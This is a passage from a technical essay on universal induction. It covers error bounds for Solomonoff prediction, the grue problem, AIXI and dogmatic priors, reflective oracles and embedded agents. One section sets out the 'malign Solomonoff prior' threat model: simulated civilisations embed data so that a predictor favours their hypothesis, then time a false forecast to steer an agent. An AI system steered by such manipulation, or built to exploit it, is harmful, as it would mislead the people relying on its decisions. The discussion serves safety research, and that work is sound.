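M(1|x) = Σ w(ν|x) · ν(1|x).

M's forecast is therefore close to μ's if most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses whose forecasts for the next bit are close to μ's. For example, if hypotheses within 0.01 of μ's forecast hold 95% of the weight, the other 5% can add at most 0.05 to the error, so M's error is at most 0.06. M can also be accurate when this condition fails, because errors can cancel. If μ's forecast is 0.5, two equally weighted hypotheses that forecast 0.4 and 0.6 average to 0.5. But if μ makes the next bit certain, all the errors are in the same direction and can't cancel, so M is accurate only if the condition holds.

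The condition can hold even when μ itself has little weight, because other hypotheses may make the same forecasts. A perfect record doesn't guarantee that it holds, because a hypothesis can fit every past bit and still be wrong about the next one.

If μ has a large share w(μ|x) after x, the total of all future errors is limited. The dominance argument applies from x onwards just as it does from the start, so the expected sum of future divergences is at most ln(1/w(μ|x)). For a share of one in a thousand, this limit is 6.9. The limit is often too high because it ignores every other hypothesis that agrees with μ. It also doesn't measure how much x has revealed about μ.

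### A bound on future errors

Suppose a world shows the same random picture forever, and each observation is the whole picture, 512 × 512 pixels at 24 bits per pixel. The picture and μ each have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits. Solomonoff's bound therefore allows millions of errors, although anyone who has seen the picture a few times will expect to see it again. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) use this example to argue for a bound that takes the history into account in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

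The obvious bound replaces K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that generates μ when given x as an extra input. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they have to add K(n), where n is the length of x. Both terms are tiny after one picture. After a long history, K(n) is usually at least log₂ n, so the bound tends to get worse as the agent learns more.

Their second bound avoids this. For every history x and every continuation y,

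log₂(μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K∗(μ|x) + K(d),

up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Multiplying the right-hand side by ln 2 gives a limit on the expected total of the future divergences.

K∗(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ after reading some initial part of x. The program reads x bit by bit and must determine when to stop, because nothing marks the end of x. Extending the history x never raises K∗, because the same program can leave the extra bits unread.

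The number d is the *randomness deficiency* of x, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), rounded up to a whole number. It measures how atypical x is of μ. If the bits come from μ, the deficiency exceeds c with probability at most 2^(−c). The bound contains only the complexity of d, which is much smaller than d when d is large.

For example, suppose a fair coin produces 1,000 zeros in a row. The deficiency is then close to 1,000, and describing a number of that size takes at most about 20 bits. M gives more zeros a high probability, and the "fair coin" hypothesis has lost nearly all its weight. But "1,000 zeros, then a fair coin" fits x perfectly, and its program is about K(1,000) bits longer than the one for "only zeros". Once the coin starts to show ones, this hypothesis gets most of the weight, so M needs only about K(1,000) bits of evidence to return to predicting a fair coin.

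The same example shows why K(μ) can't bound the error after a fixed history. A fair coin has a very short program, but after n zeros M's error can reach about K(n) bits, which has no upper limit as n varies. Solomonoff's bound is an average over histories, and such runs are too improbable to affect it much.

Chernov and colleagues had to invent K∗ because ordinary conditional complexity reveals the length of x. Suppose a world prints n zeros and then ones forever, and let x be the n zeros. A short program can count the zeros in x and generate "this many zeros, then ones", so K(μ|x) is tiny. The deficiency is also small. But M gives the next bit, a 1, a probability of only about 2^(−K(n)), so a bound made of these two terms would be false. An agent watching the zeros arrive has no sign that the n-th is the last. The programs that define K∗ also get no signal that x has ended, so they must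 contain n themselves. K∗(μ|x) is therefore about K(n), and the bound holds when K∗ replaces K.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as μ after x, then uses the fact that M dominates it. For a chosen number d, the probability under μ that a sequence begins with a history whose deficiency exceeds d is at most 2^(−d). We can therefore multiply μ's weights on all continuations of these histories by 2^d without the total exceeding 1.

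If d is just below the deficiency of x, then 2^d is roughly M(x)/μ(x). The new hypothesis therefore gives the string xy a weight of about M(x) · μ(y|x), which is what M(xy) would be if M(y|x) equaled μ(y|x). Given d and μ, a program can approximate the new hypothesis from below, so M(xy) is at least about 2^(−K(d)−K(μ)) times this weight. Dividing by M(x) and taking logarithms gives a bound with K(μ) in place of K∗(μ|x).

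To replace K(μ), Chernov and colleagues combine the constructions for all possible measures into one hypothesis. At each history, a measure gets the weight 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that generates the measure from a suitable initial part of that history. The combined hypothesis is valid only if these weights total at most 1 along every history. They do, because each program itself determines when it stops reading, which guarantees that no program that counts along a history is the beginning of another that counts along it.

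The improvement can be large. Suppose a world repeats a block of n zeros and a 1 forever, and K(n) is 1,000 bits. After one block, the bound that uses the length of x is about 1,000 bits. In the new bound, K∗ is close to zero because a short program can read the block and repeat it. The deficiency is about −1,000, so K(d) is at most about 20 bits.

An agent can't calculate the bound for itself, since both terms depend on the unknown μ. M may also still predict well when the bound is large. Chernov and colleagues expect that for most sequences K∗ eventually falls below a constant that is the same for every μ, but they have not proved this.

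### Comparing the history with the world

Müller proposes a simpler test that compares K(x) with K(μ). He wants to know when an observer's own probabilities match the ones that somebody else's world assigns to that observer, but the test applies to any use of M.

In *Law without law*, Müller argues that forecasts generally fail if K(x) is far smaller than K(μ). A program little longer than K(x) bits can print x and then continue arbitrarily. Since it fits x perfectly, its posterior weight exceeds that of μ by a factor of at least about 2^(K(μ)−K(x)). Müller presents this as a reasonable conjecture, not a theorem.

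The argument does show that μ has very little weight, but other hypotheses may still agree with μ about the next bits. Suppose a world prints a million zeros and then repeats a random 1,000-bit key forever. After 500,000 zeros, K(x) is a few dozen bits and K(μ) is more than 1,000. M still correctly gives the next bit a probability close to 1 of being 0, because the hypothesis "only zeros" agrees with μ for another 500,000 steps. M can therefore forecast well for a long but limited period even when K(x) is very low.

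The converse is false, although *Realism about the external world*, which Müller wrote with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, states it. The following counterexample, which comes from neither paper, shows that K(x) can be much greater than K(μ) without M's forecasts being close to μ's.

Suppose the world tosses a fair coin for the first million steps, instead of printing zeros, and then repeats the 1,000-bit key. K(μ) is still a little over 1,000 bits, mostly for the key. After the million tosses, K(x) is about 1,000,000 bits, nearly a thousand times K(μ), but the tosses contain no information about the key. Averaged over all possible keys, any predictor that guesses each bit before seeing it will get 500 of the 1,000 bits wrong the first time the key appears, even if it uses M.

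The bound of Chernov and colleagues gives the right answer here. Just before the key appears, K∗(μ|x) is about 1,000 bits. After the key has appeared once, K∗(μ|x) is at most a few dozen bits, because a program of that length can skip the first million bits, read the next thousand and repeat them. The deficiency term adds at most about 20 bits. The key's first appearance raises K(x) by only 0.1%.

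K(x) is a poor guide to whether an agent has enough information because it counts noise as information. This is true even in a world without a hidden key. Suppose a coin shows 1 with probability 0.6, the only rival hypothesis is a fair coin, and the true hypothesis has a program 10 bits longer. Each toss shifts the odds towards the truth by 0.029 bits on average. After 200 tosses, K(x) is close to 200 bits, but the evidence for the true hypothesis is only about 5.8 bits. The fair coin is still favoured by about 18 to 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 remains close to 0.5.

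Müller (2020) also gives a better test. He notes that the weight will concentrate on μ if x is typical of μ, μ is simple, and every rival is either much more complex or a much worse explanation of x. The hidden-key example fails the condition on rivals, because a world with a different key is no more complex and explains the tosses equally well. These conditions are stricter than good forecasts require, since some rivals may agree with μ about what comes next, but they take account of the posterior weights and not just the amount of data.

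### What the choice of machine can decide

For any finite history x and almost any forecast of the next bit, some universal machine has a prior that gives that forecast. For example, a machine V could start by reading ten input bits. If all ten are 0, V then simulates a universal machine U. Otherwise, it prints x followed by ones forever. V is universal because adding ten zeros to the front of any program for U gives a program for V with the same output. If the input bits are fair coin flips, V prints x followed by a 1 with probability at least 1,023/1,024, so its prior gives a probability above 99.9% that the next bit after x is 1. If V printed zeros instead of ones after x, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be above 99.9%.

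The distortion is limited because V adds at most 10 bits to the complexity of any measure, which raises the limit on the total divergence by 6.9. More generally, if two machines can imitate each other with 100 extra bits, the odds they assign to any pair of hypotheses differ by a factor of at most 2^200, which 200 bits of evidence can offset. The ratio between the probabilities that two ordinary coins give a sequence has no such limit. A run of 1,000 ones is about 400 million times as likely from a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.51 as from a fair coin, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the run.

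*Realism about the external world* accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine, which in practice means predictions from long histories. The machine must also stay the same as the data accumulate. Otherwise, someone could choose a new machine like V for each x, and no amount of data would be enough. McQueen and Müller compare the vagueness of "long" with that of "small" in perturbation theory, where physicists rely on a quantity being small without defining exactly how small. This may be enough for a physicist, but it doesn't determine whether a particular x is long enough.

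### Grue

Evidence can outweigh a difference in prior odds only if the hypotheses disagree about the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" involves two hypotheses that agree about all the data so far. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

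Müller translates the riddle into bits. Under one rule, every bit is 1, and under the other, the bits are 1 up to position N and 0 afterwards. A run of n ones fits both rules if n is at most N. Müller proves that if a program can check a regularity, and the regularity can always continue for another step, the probability that it will hold at the next step gets closer to 1 the longer it has held. The theorem applies to both rules, so it can't be used to choose between them before step N.

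M does give the constant rule more weight, because the program for the switching rule must also specify N. If N is a typical number of about a million, this takes at least about 20 bits, so the constant rule gets at least about a million times the weight. As with the planet and its simulation, the data can't change this ratio before step N.

Goodman answered appeals of this kind by pointing out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need the date to define "green". Reference machines have the same symmetry. Suppose V imitates U but inverts every bit it prints after position N. The program that prints only ones on U then prints ones up to position N and zeros after it on V, and the constant sequence needs a longer program on V. The convergence theorem holds for both machines, so it gives no reason to choose U.

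The error bound limits how often a predictor built on a grue-like machine V can assign a high probability to a switch that never comes. Suppose the constant sequence of ones has a 30-bit program on V. If the observed sequence is all ones, the predictor's errors total at most 20.8, so it can give a 0 a probability above 0.1 at no more than 207 steps. The bound doesn't rule out a wrong prediction about a particular date.

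### Hypotheses that contain strategists

A hypothesis that switches at step N must usually include a description of N. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some hypotheses could leave out most of this description because intelligent beings inside them would choose when to switch.

Some short programs simulate universes with simple physics, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them. Suppose a civilisation in such a universe discovers how short its universe's program is. It can infer that events in its universe contribute to the universal prior, and that agents elsewhere may use this prior to make important decisions. If it wants to influence one of these agents, it can work out what that agent observes and write the same bits where a simple read-out function would pick them up. The simulated universe and the read-out function form one of the hypotheses in M.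 This hypothesis predicts the agent's observations correctly until the civilisation decides that a false prediction would serve its purposes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with further examples.

Until the strategic hypothesis makes its false prediction, it and the true hypothesis both fit the data, so their relative weights depend on the lengths of their programs. The true hypothesis may have to pick out a particular camera on a particular planet, which Christiano argues takes many bits in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. If physics were the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule, the data on a moving hard drive would be an obscure pattern of cells, and a program would need a great deal of extra code to read it. A civilisation that understood its physics could put its message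 where a short program could read it, such as in the most energetic events in its universe. Specifying what the civilisation does may also take few bits, since a plan it would adopt with probability 1% adds only about 7 bits.

If the strategic program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, it has 1,024 times the weight, and M makes the same false prediction. The bound on total error still holds. In a deterministic world, an agent that starts with only these two hypotheses can make at most ten wrong guesses, but the strategist can time them to do the most harm. Hutter's loss bounds assume that the loss from any single prediction is at most 1, while Christiano's argument concerns predictions for which the loss could be enormous.

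A critic in the same discussion objected that the civilisation can't learn how to send its message. The simulated physics doesn't depend on what the program prints, so nothing inside the universe is evidence about which events the read-out function records. A small machine with 80 output instructions and three options for each has 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help in guessing among them. Christiano replied that the civilisation can write to many places at once instead of guessing the right one, and that it only needs to reach a larger share of the possible read-out functions than the share that happens to record one particular camera. He seems right that these are the two shares to compare, but neither side calculated them.

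Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the strategists need to understand a predictor well enough to control it, using less computing power than it takes to run it. One reply is that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so the strategists might be able to reason about M's forecasts without calculating them. This doesn't show that they could do so accurately enough.

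M may give a high probability to being in a simulation that someone will tamper with, but this might not be a mistake, because perhaps an agent should take that possibility seriously. Wyeth (2025) describes this doubt in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, but has since partly changed his mind. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the problem doesn't depend much on Solomonoff's prior. If so, replacing M with another prior that also gives simulations a significant probability might not remove it.

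The strategists face a further difficulty, raised in the comments on Wyeth's post. Many simple universes might contain civilisations with different aims, and their false predictions would partly cancel out unless the civilisations coordinated or wanted similar things. Wyeth lists coordination as one of the argument's requirements, but adds that the civilisations' aims might have enough in common to push predictions in the same direction.

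In the same comments, one person defends approximations to M that limit the length and running time of programs, because their error is still bounded relative to the programs they include. Another answers that a strategic hypothesis can stay well within the bound by predicting correctly almost all the time. A time limit would probably exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the true hypothesis might not be in the average, and the agent would have to rely on approximations. The defender replies that most of science relies on approximations too. That is a good reason to expect accurate forecasts on average, but it doesn't address when the errors happen. The strategic hypothesis loses its weight only after the agent has acted on a false prediction, and some actions can't be undone.

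## Agents that act and belong to the world they predict

An agent that acts chooses part of what it will observe, so it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. It is also part of the world it predicts, which may contain other agents trying to predict it.

### Histories with actions

The history of an acting agent alternates between actions and observations: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* gives the probability of each possible observation after any history and action, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action after any history. Together they generate a measure on histories. The agent's state must retain the actions as well as the observations. For example, if the agent presses a lever and gets a reward of 0, the reward is evidence about that lever only if the agent remembers pressing it.

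Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to acting agents in 2000 with a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI replaces M with ξ, an average of all lower semicomputable environments in which each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). It compares all plans for responding to future observations and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward under ξ. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

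Dominance still holds, but only along the path the agent takes. Suppose the true environment is μ and the agent follows a policy π. The probability of a history is the product of π's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The factors from π are the same under μ and ξ, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. ξ therefore gives every history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. As a result, forecasts of the whole future converge with probability one as long as the agent keeps following π. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this on-policy convergence. AIXI learns the value of its own behavior, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

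### An action that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent has two levers and knows that the left one always gives a reward of 0.6. It has two hypotheses about the right lever: it gives a reward of 1 every time, or it never gives any reward. Rewards count 10% less with each step of delay, and we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total. Pressing the left lever forever is then worth 0.6.

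Let p be the probability the agent gives to the right lever being the better one. If it tries the right lever and it pays, the agent can keep pressing it, which is worth 1. If it doesn't pay, the agent loses one step and goes back to the left lever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The experiment is worthwhile only if

p + 0.54 · (1 − p) > 0.6,

which means that p must be above about 0.13.

If p is 0.1, the agent presses the left lever and receives 0.6. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so p stays at 0.1 and the agent keeps pressing the left lever forever. Its forecasts of its own observations are perfect from the first step, as the theorem allows. But if the right lever does give a reward of 1, the agent receives 0.4 less than it could at every step, and its probability for that reward stays too low by 0.9.

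A more patient agent would experiment more readily. If rewards lose only 1% of their value per step, the threshold for p falls to about 0.015. However, patience doesn't help if a mistake can't be undone. Suppose pressing the right lever also breaks the left one if the right one doesn't pay. The experiment is then worth only p, so the agent needs p above 0.6, however little it discounts the future.

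### Priors that prevent exploration

For pure prediction, changing the universal machine raises the bound on total error by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as AIXI's expected reward from π stays above some small amount ε.

The construction starts with an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. The new mixture is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, which is still universal because it contains a fixed share of ξ. As long as the agent follows π, both parts give every observation the same probability, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, ν keeps about 91% of the weight. Any departure from π is therefore worth at most 0.091, even if ξ gives the maximum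 reward for it. AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.1.

Goodman's "green" and "grue" also agree about all the data so far, but observations made after the date in grue's definition will eventually separate them. Here the agent's own choices prevent the observations that would separate the hypotheses. The same change of prior would do little harm to an agent that only predicts. The new mixture gives the old one a weight of 5%, so the upper bound on total divergence rises by at most ln 20, or about 3.0.

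The loss of reward can be severe even on simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a prior that predicts punishment for deviating from π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

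Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for agents that live for a fixed number of steps, m, and whose actions are single bits. Its machine reads m random bits, each of which determines whether one of the agent's actions is flipped before it reaches the original machine. The original machine therefore receives random bits whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but they have no general criterion for a natural machine.

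One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero for every universal machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. Exploring more can therefore remove the dependence on the prior but introduce a risk of irreversible harm, and the convergence theorem does not establish which is worse.

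### An agent's own actions as evidence

AIXI uses its actions to interpret its observations but learns nothing from the actions themselves. When it takes action a after history h and observes o, it multiplies the weight of each environment ν by ν(o|h, a) and rescales the weights. Environments don't assign probabilities to actions, so an action alone can't change the environments' relative weights.

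A hypothesis can also generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. We call such a hypothesis a *universe*, λ. If the agent treats its actions as evidence, it multiplies the weight of λ by λ(a|h) · λ(o|h, a).

The extra factor can change a decision. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In one, the agent presses the right lever with probability 0.9, and that lever pays. In the other, it presses the right lever with probability 0.1, and the lever doesn't pay. If the agent counts its action as evidence, pressing the right lever raises the weight of the first universe to 0.9, so it expects to be paid with probability 0.9. If it doesn't count its action as evidence, the probability stays at 0.5.

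Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that an agent shouldn't learn from its own actions. Ortega's hypotheses generate whole histories, including actions, but the agent treats its actions as interventions, like an experimenter setting a dial, and leaves λ(a|h) out of the update. Ortega considers two programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds to every action but different predictions about what the agent will do. An action then reveals nothing about the world, yet counting it as evidence would shift weight towards the program that predicted it.

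This could be self-fulfilling for an agent that, like Ortega's, chooses its actions at random according to its beliefs. If one program always presses the left lever and the other always presses the right, the first press would rule out one of them. The agent would then press the same lever forever, although it had learned nothing about either lever.

Ortega's agent learns how to act from demonstrations instead. When an action is due, a random draw determines whether the agent or the world supplies it. The agent doesn't know the outcome in advance, and the draw is independent of what the world would have done. The agent treats the world's actions as observations, so it can learn from them. Ortega proves that on the agent's own turns, the total expected divergence between its action probabilities and the world's is at most r · C. Here C is the usual limit for prediction, and r is the highest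 odds that the agent gets the turn.

If the world has a 100-bit program and the draw is fair, this limit is 69.3. If the agent acts nine times out of ten, the limit is nine times as high, about 624. The proof requires the random draw because, if the agent could tell demonstrations from its own turns in advance, a hypothesis could predict every demonstration correctly and still give a different action when the agent had to act.

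*Self-AIXI* uses its actions as evidence only about itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives this agent one mixture over environments, which learns only from observations, and another over policies the agent might be following, which learns only from its actions. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming its later behavior follows the policy mixture. It thus looks for a one-step improvement on its predicted behavior, and the policy mixture gradually learns to predict that it will keep making such improvements.

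Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero under two main assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The second, which they call "sensible off-policy", is roughly that taking an arbitrary action doesn't make the later shortfall from optimal behavior much larger. They conjecture that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases, and they don't construct an interesting class of policies that satisfies the first.

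*Joint AIXI* applies the ordinary prior M to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so its actions count as evidence about everything. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that its predictions can fail to converge even when the environment just copies each action into the next observation. They adapt the result of Lattimore and colleagues on doubled bits, with the actions as the original bits and the observations as the copies. As before, normalising M solves the problem if the environment is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter's proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so they leave open whether Joint AIXI would ever choose actions that cause the failure.

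### The grain of truth

AIXI can satisfy the convergence theorem even though its own actions are incomputable, because it treats them as inputs. But if its observations depend on another AIXI, they may follow a measure that no program can approximate from below. The true environment would then be outside the class that ξ averages over, so the theorem would not apply. This problem does not arise if the other agent has no effect on what the first one observes.

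The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described the missing condition in 1993. An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive weight to the process that generates its history. The mixture then dominates the true measure, which is all the convergence proof requires. When several agents learn about each other, the hypotheses must also include the strategies that the agents adopt because of their beliefs.

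This second requirement is hard to meet. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might follow. If the first player's best response isn't on the second player's list, the second player can add it. But adding it changes the second player's beliefs and perhaps their best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list. If the first player adds it, the first player's best response can change too, and so on.

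A small list of strategies can avoid the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In any single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown date or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until shortly before the other player seems likely to stop. This strategy is also on the list, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth, although they cover only one game and one narrow family of strategies.

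### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts, but not whether a program that uses the halting oracle does. That would take a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle would in turn need an even stronger one to determine whether they halt. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this hierarchy with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

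Each question gives the oracle a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T prints a 1 after x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random prevents a contradiction. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints a 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, T never prints a 1, and if it always answers no, T always prints a 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, because T then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed.

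The oracle must also handle programs that may never print anything. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats the probability of a 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5 and assigns the rest to 0. This turns every program into a full probability measure, so listing all the programs that use the oracle also lists all the measures in the class. That removes the obstacle that forced Solomonoff's theory to use semimeasures.

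An average over this list, with computable weights that sum to one, also belongs to the class. A program can find any of the probabilities by comparing it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten comparisons locate it to within 1/1,024. The predictor's hypotheses can therefore include programs that read the predictor's own forecasts and respond to them. Solomonoff's theory has no such hypotheses, because no ordinary program can calculate M's forecasts.

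The adversary that always chose the less probable bit can't defeat this predictor permanently. Suppose the adversary asks the oracle whether the predicted probability of a 1 is above 1/2 and prints a 0 if the answer is yes. The adversary is now one of the predictor's hypotheses. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.1, and the other hypotheses together always assign a probability of 0.8 to a 1.

- At the first step, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.72, so the adversary prints a 0. This raises its weight to about 0.36.
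- At the second step, the prediction is about 0.51. The adversary prints another 0, and its weight rises to about 0.74.
- At the third step, the only consistent prediction is exactly 0.5. The oracle answers at random, and the adversary prints a 1 with probability 0.39.

The error has fallen from 0.72 to 0.11. As the adversary's weight approaches 1, the probability that it prints a 1 approaches 1/2, so the predictor is right about it. The earlier argument that any predictor must fail on some source of its own complexity relied on an adversary that could always respond definitely to the prediction. The oracle does not provide the information needed for a definite response at exactly the point where such a response would cause a contradiction.

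Choosing the best action works in a similar way. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a program that prints the name of one action with probability ½(1 + V − W), where V is that action's value and W is the value of the alternative. This probability is above ½ exactly when the first action is better, so a single oracle query is enough to choose between them. Computing the two values ever more precisely would not be enough, because the computation would never end if they were equal. The optimal strategy therefore also belongs to the class, which completes the grain of truth.

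### What reflective oracles restore

With such a class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about repeated games applies to agents with very general beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues consider players who know the game but not each other's strategies. Each player's beliefs dominate every strategy that a program with the oracle can follow, including all computable ones, and each player responds optimally. With probability one, their play eventually becomes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

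In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the next round eventually choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. They randomise, without being told to, because their two options come to have exactly equal values and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

If the players don't know the game, acting optimally under their beliefs may again lead them to explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the lever example, an agent with p = 0.1 would try the right lever on about one draw in ten and so find out whether it gives a reward. For any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy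 is within a small amount of the best response tends to 1, even if the players don't know at the start that other players exist.

Wyeth and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with two earlier impossibility theorems that seemed to rule such results out. John Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can meet four apparently reasonable conditions together. Wyeth and colleagues' class doesn't meet the condition that every random strategy must have a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the random strategy makes reasonably probable. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if small random changes to the rewards prevent exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such changes would involve arbitrary real numbers, which their countable class excludes.

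Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and that the strategies that use it are too. This makes the theory closer to computable than AIXI, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they break ties and complete programs that stop printing, so they can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They find it more plausible for an agent that predicts itself, and suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture. The assumption does seem much easier to defend for a single agent, because the agent can use one oracle for all its beliefs, and the convergence results should still hold if the true environment uses no oracle. Wyeth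 and colleagues also use the oracle to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which satisfies the first assumption that Catt and colleagues needed.

### A universe that includes the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach in which an agent treats its actions as evidence about the whole universe. The agent has a single mixture, ρ, over universes that generate both its actions and its observations, so it must retain both in its history. It derives from ρ a model of its own behavior, ρ(a|h), and a model of how the world responds, ρ(o|h, a).

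The difference from AIXI is clearest when an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent is 90% sure that its opponent will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of 0.54 and defecting 0.28. An agent that treats its action as an intervention assigns the same probability to its opponent cooperating whichever action it considers, so defecting has an expected value at least 0.2 higher.

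Ortega's argument against learning from one's own actions applies to programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds, so the action carries no information about anything else. It doesn't settle this case, because a copy's choice is a fact about the world and the agent's own choice is good evidence for it. Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes the action that would be the best news, while under causal decision theory it considers only what the action would bring about. Convergence doesn't show which theory is right, because two agents can predict everything they observe equally well and still disagree about an action neither of them takes.

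A simplicity prior makes such links between agents common. Suppose an agent's policy has a 1,000-bit program. Adding a second agent with the same policy to the description of a universe might take only 10 more bits, because the description can reuse that program, whereas adding one with one particular unrelated policy might take another 1,000. The prior then favors the copy over that alternative by 2^990 to 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

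Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem for predictions requires only a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture ρ must dominate the true universe, which consists of the environment and the agent's actual policy. If it does, its forecasts of future actions and observations converge to the truth with probability one. For an agent that plans with ρ, the mixture must also give every possible history a positive probability, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty". Otherwise, some actions would have no defined consequences. Including one universe that generates every action and observation at random satisfies this condition, but it doesn't make the forecasts for untried actions accurate.

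The grain of truth is harder to secure here than for an ordinary environment, because the agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior can also change the universe that the prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. This new oracle answers queries about the predictions of ρ, an average over programs that can query the same oracle.

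The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff's original theory because it leaves out the weight of programs that stop printing instead of assigning it to other outputs. However, all agents that use it must have the same prior. They can ask only a bounded number of questions per action, so they can't plan optimally over an infinite future. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

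Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents looking a fixed number of steps ahead converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs and those beliefs match what it observes. The proof needs further assumptions, including a version of Catt and colleagues' "sensible off-policy" condition, which Meulemans and colleagues report fails for Solomonoff mixtures. They can drop this condition if the agents look ever further ahead and calculate ever more accurately. Even then, an agent can keep false beliefs about actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its opponent would copy a defection may keep cooperating and so never learn that it is wrong.

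## Universal induction as the law of an observer's own states

In the setting described so far, the world determines what an agent observes, and the agent uses universal induction to predict it. In Müller's theory of algorithmic idealism, the probabilities of universal induction are instead the actual chances of what an observer experiences next, and the external world is an assumption that usually helps to predict them.

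Müller motivates the idea with cases in which a full description of the world seems to leave a question open. In one, a dying patient in 2048 has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it on a computer. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a former physicist, answers that there is a human being now and a computer running a program later, and that there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated person wouldn't help, because they would remember being the patient in either case. Müller thinks the question has an answer, and that the rule that determines the answer should also apply in ordinary life.

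### The two postulates

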